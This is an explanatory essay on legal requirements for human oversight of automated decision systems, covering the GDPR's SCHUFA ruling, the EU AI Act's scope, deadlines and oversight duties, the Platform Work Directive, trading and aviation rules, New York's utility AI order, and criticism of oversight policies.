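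The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of information about people. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In its SCHUFA judgment (*OQ v Land Hessen*, CJEU 2023), the EU's highest court made it harder for organisations to avoid this rule by having an employee approve each result.

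SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down an applicant, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how such scores work, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the decisions. The court held that the score was itself a decision, because lenders drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If the score had not counted as a decision, neither company would have had to explain the result properly, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender didn't know how the score worked.

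Such scores can still be lawful after the judgment. Article 22 allows a fully automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The person can then ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

The same reasoning could apply to a recommendation that staff nearly always accept. Suppose a delivery company's software reviews 1,000 drivers and recommends suspending 50 of them. Staff make the final decision, and in both of these cases they accept 98% of the recommendations:

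| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep" recommendations accepted | 950 of 950 | 931 of 950 |
| "Suspend" recommendations accepted | 30 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| All recommendations accepted | 98% | 98% |

Company B is much closer to SCHUFA, because a bad result from its software almost always leads to a suspension. The overall acceptance rate doesn't show this difference, so a court would need to know how often staff follow the recommendations that hurt people.

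Even for Company B, the outcome is uncertain. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the SCHUFA ruling rested on a factual finding about what banks did with the score. Company B's staff may have investigated all 50 drivers and found that the software was right about 49. SCHUFA also involved two companies, each with part of the information. Company B has all the information and can itself explain the suspension, so the gap in protection that worried the court would be smaller. The company's best evidence would be records of what staff checked and which bad recommendations they rejected.

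Most decisions on grids and in traffic control fall outside Article 22, because the GDPR covers only the processing of personal data. Software that relieves an overloaded line uses line loadings, prices and weather, so it may leave a whole district without power without processing information about any resident. Software that delays a train or regroups airspace does not process personal data either. Article 22 could apply if a supplier's software used payment records to choose which households to disconnect, or if a railway's software used drivers' performance records to decide who loses shifts.

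### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies whether or not a system uses personal data, but it covers only AI. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce results such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It is unclear whether this includes conventional optimisers. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not binding, list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques of AI. Yet they exclude systems that improve or speed up well-established mathematical optimisation, even some that use machine learning, as well as a chess program that searches through moves using fixed rules. The chess program resembles Krame Kadurha and colleagues' grid controller, which simulates each candidate action and has no learned component.

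The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objects to this in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, noting that the same guidelines give optimising a cost function as an example of an AI system's objective. The European Parliament and Council's 2026 amendments to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, add to the doubt because they list "AI systems based on search and optimisation" among the technologies that certification bodies may apply to assess. A European grid company therefore can't be sure whether the Act covers a conventional dispatch optimiser, though a policy trained by reinforcement learning would almost certainly count as AI.

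The strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems. For infrastructure, the Act lists six areas: critical digital infrastructure, road traffic management, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A system in these areas is high-risk only if it is meant to be a safety component, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

The 2026 amendments define a safety component as one that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency or performance does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems appear narrower. According to another law firm, Cuatrecasas, they require the system to directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and they exclude functions that merely inform or optimise.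 A recital (an explanatory passage) in the original Act narrows the category further, to protective systems that the infrastructure can function without, such as water-pressure monitoring.

In the invented case, a learned system that recommends how to relieve the overloaded line is probably a safety component if the supplier sells it to prevent overloads. If the supplier sells it to reduce the cost of dispatch, it looks like an optimisation tool, but its failure may still overload the line and cut off someone who depends on an electric ventilator. The amended Act seems to treat such a system as a safety component, while the draft guidelines and the recital suggest the opposite. This matters because many of the most consequential decision systems both save money and keep the grid within its limits.

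A supplier can also argue that a listed system poses no significant risk because it only does preparatory work. According to Cuatrecasas, this argument fails under the draft guidelines if the system produces a specific recommendation.

In some other industries, the Act's requirements apply indirectly, through the industry's own rules. When the Commission writes aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take the Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI into account. Railways and road vehicles have similar arrangements, so a robotaxi's driving software comes mainly under vehicle law. Trading software is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

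### Which dates now apply

None of the high-risk duties applied in December 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Systems | Original date | Date since the July 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, including electricity supply and road traffic | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
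| High-risk systems for public authorities that are already in use | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless they are intended for public authorities or their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model of a system, not only the copies already installed. If a supplier lawfully sells one copy of a control-room assistant in November 2027, a grid company could install another copy of the same design in 2030 without the new duties. This gives companies a reason to keep old designs unchanged, even those that would benefit from better oversight. Retraining a learned policy might count as a significant change, and companies that retrain every few months will need to know whether it does.

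### What suppliers and users must do

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
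- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

Article 26 covers the organisations that use these systems. They must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and representative enough. If they have reason to think normal use may create a serious risk, they must suspend the system and inform the supplier and the authorities. A grid company can suspend its system safely only if it has a fallback with enough capacity, which NATS lacked in 2023.

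A user also takes on the supplier's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a grid company could take on these duties if it bought a forecasting tool and connected it to its breakers.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months. For infrastructure, the recorded events must help identify risks and monitor the system's operation. The article doesn't explicitly require a record of what the operator saw, how long they had or why they agreed. A log could meet the minimum and still leave out much of what investigators need. Six months is also too short for studying rare failures, because it can take years of records to show that their rate has changed.

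Some public bodies and private providers of public services must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The Act exempts critical-infrastructure uses from this assessment, so this rule does not require a grid company to check whether its software keeps cutting power to the same district.

### Can people oversee a system that acts in seconds?

During the Iberian blackout, operators had less than a minute to respond to the final voltage rise. If a learned controller had switched the reactors in that time, nobody could have assessed each action first. Could such a controller comply with Article 14?

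The argument against it is based on the requirement that people be able to override the system "in any particular situation". Overriding a system after it has done the damage is useless, so on a strict reading some fast systems could never comply.

Read as a whole, Article 14 probably doesn't require a human in the loop for every grid action. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and suppliers can build some of the measures into the system itself. The Act requires approval before action only for certain systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators did not extend that rule to infrastructure.

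On this reading, a company could comply by deciding in advance when the controller may act, limiting the size of its actions, testing its fallback and letting operators switch it off before trouble starts. Operators could also disconnect a reactor afterwards if the controller made a mistake. The argument is weaker for actions that people can't undo, because operators couldn't use their power to reverse them. No court has had to choose between these readings, since the duty does not yet apply.

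The problem also does not arise for many of the fastest automatic actions on today's grids, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. For example, a relay that disconnects a line at a fixed current is not AI under the Act.

### Software that assigns work to people

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 deals directly with the decision systems that delivery and ride-hailing apps use to choose which worker gets which job. EU institutions expect it to improve protection for more than 28 million people, according to *A window of opportunity at risk* in Internet Policy Review.

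The directive avoids the main difficulty in SCHUFA because it covers systems that "take or support" decisions, so a company can't escape it by adding an employee who approves every recommendation. The decisions covered include those about access to jobs, pay, working time and the suspension of accounts.

Under the directive, software can still assign each delivery in a fraction of a second, but a person must make any decision to suspend or close an account. After a decision that significantly affects them, workers can ask for an explanation. If the company suspends or closes an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If a worker asks for a review, the company must give a proper answer within two weeks. At least every two years, companies must also evaluate how their automated decisions affect workers. The staff who do this need the authority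 to override the software, and the directive protects them from dismissal for doing so.

The type of review the directive requires thus depends on the time available. A worker can wait two weeks for an answer about one badly assigned delivery, but losing an account may stop their income immediately.

These protections depend on national laws, which states had to have in place by 2 December 2026, as Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains. Preparation was uneven. Ireland had begun work on its legislation, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, while CMS's *From gig to guarantee* (undated) reported that Hungary had taken no steps. In Germany, unions, employers and scholars disagreed about how to classify and regulate the work. Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive* described uncertainty ahead of the deadline about how states would carry out the directive. If a state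 is late, the Commission can take it to court, but a worker generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company.

### What sector rules demand

Trading rules contain the most specific technical requirements. Under the US market access rule of 2010, brokers must have automatic controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose price or size suggests a mistake. The broker must control these limits itself and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The SEC found that Knight Capital had broken this rule in 2012, so a binding rule does not guarantee working controls.

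The EU's 2017 standard for algorithmic trading requires similar limits on price, value and volume. It also requires a kill function that can immediately cancel all of a firm's unexecuted orders. After a strategy has run a preset number of times, the system must disable it until a designated employee turns it back on. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds. At the rate Knight's unwanted positions grew, a firm could build up $12.5 million of them before the alert. Automatic limits therefore have to stop the first losses before people decide what to do next.

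Cancelling orders is a relatively safe way to stop a trading program, but aviation and power need rules for how the process continues without the software. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, published its first detailed proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025. It covers machine-learning systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. It sets out how developers could show that training data and learned models are sound, and how people and AI should share tasks. The 2026 amendments require the Commission to take into account the AI Act's requirements on oversight and logs, but not the users' duties in Article 26, in several kinds of aviation rules.

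The US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in other countries have published joint principles for using AI in industrial control. Wills summarises them for plant operators in *CISA’s AI Guidance to Power Plants*. Operators should establish whether an AI system only gives advice or can control equipment, since advice generally carries less risk. They should know how to check its output against other sensors and how to keep the plant running if the AI fails. They should also keep logs and watch for drift.

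| Rule | Main demand | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | Automatic limits that block orders | Yes |
| EU standard for algorithmic trading | Automatic limits, a kill function and fast alerts | Yes |
| EASA's 2025 proposal | Evidence that learned models are sound and that people can work with them | No |
| CISA's joint principles | Human oversight, logs and a way to continue without AI | No |
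| NERC's 2024 white paper | Operators have the final say on AI-generated actions | No |

The binding rules in this table specify what the machine must do, while the voluntary ones rely more on people. One reason may be that an examiner can test a limit by sending an order that exceeds it, whereas testing whether an operator has the final say is much harder.

### New York asks utilities what they use

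On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that utilities must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with common governance frameworks. The commission was concerned about false output, configuration errors, cyberattacks and software that breaks down in unfamiliar conditions.

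The order defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. Unlike the EU's definition, it does not require the system to infer how to produce its output. Read literally, it could include conventional optimisers, so the lists may cover systems that European law leaves out.

The reporting duty is binding, but it does not limit what the software may do. The known uses include predicting power cuts, inspecting equipment and examining drone images of vegetation near power lines, none of which directly controls the grid. A separate body, the New York Independent System Operator, dispatches the state's power plants. The lists would be more useful for judging oversight if utilities also reported which actions each system can carry out, how long staff have to intervene and what happens when the system stops.

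### Do oversight duties protect people or excuse weak systems?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee software used by governments. Green argues that the policies have two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies ask, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Second, the policies therefore make faulty software look acceptable, because a person seems to be catching its mistakes, and they let agencies and suppliers shift responsibility to that person.

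The criticism applies to parts of the AI Act. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but a person can know about the bias and still follow bad advice. Article 26 requires competent staff but sets no standard for how many errors they should catch. A company could train its operators, give them a stop button and keep its logs for six months without finding out whether the operators would notice a dangerous recommendation.

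Supporters of oversight duties can reply that regulators could make these duties testable, for example by setting a minimum catch rate for errors planted in simulator sessions. If the minimum were 80%, operators who caught 89 of 100 planted errors would meet it, with a 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 94%. The same sessions would show how many good recommendations the operators rejected and whether their slowest responses came in time. Operators may check more carefully in a test than at work, so a pass would be weaker evidence of how they perform on the job than a failure would be.

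Green's proposal is similar to this reply. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would have to be able to review and approve the agency's case before the system went into use. Green studied policies on government use of algorithms, where people often have days to review a decision, but on a power grid, a test may show that nobody can catch the errors in time. The regulator would then have to require technical limits that work without a person, or refuse to let the system act.
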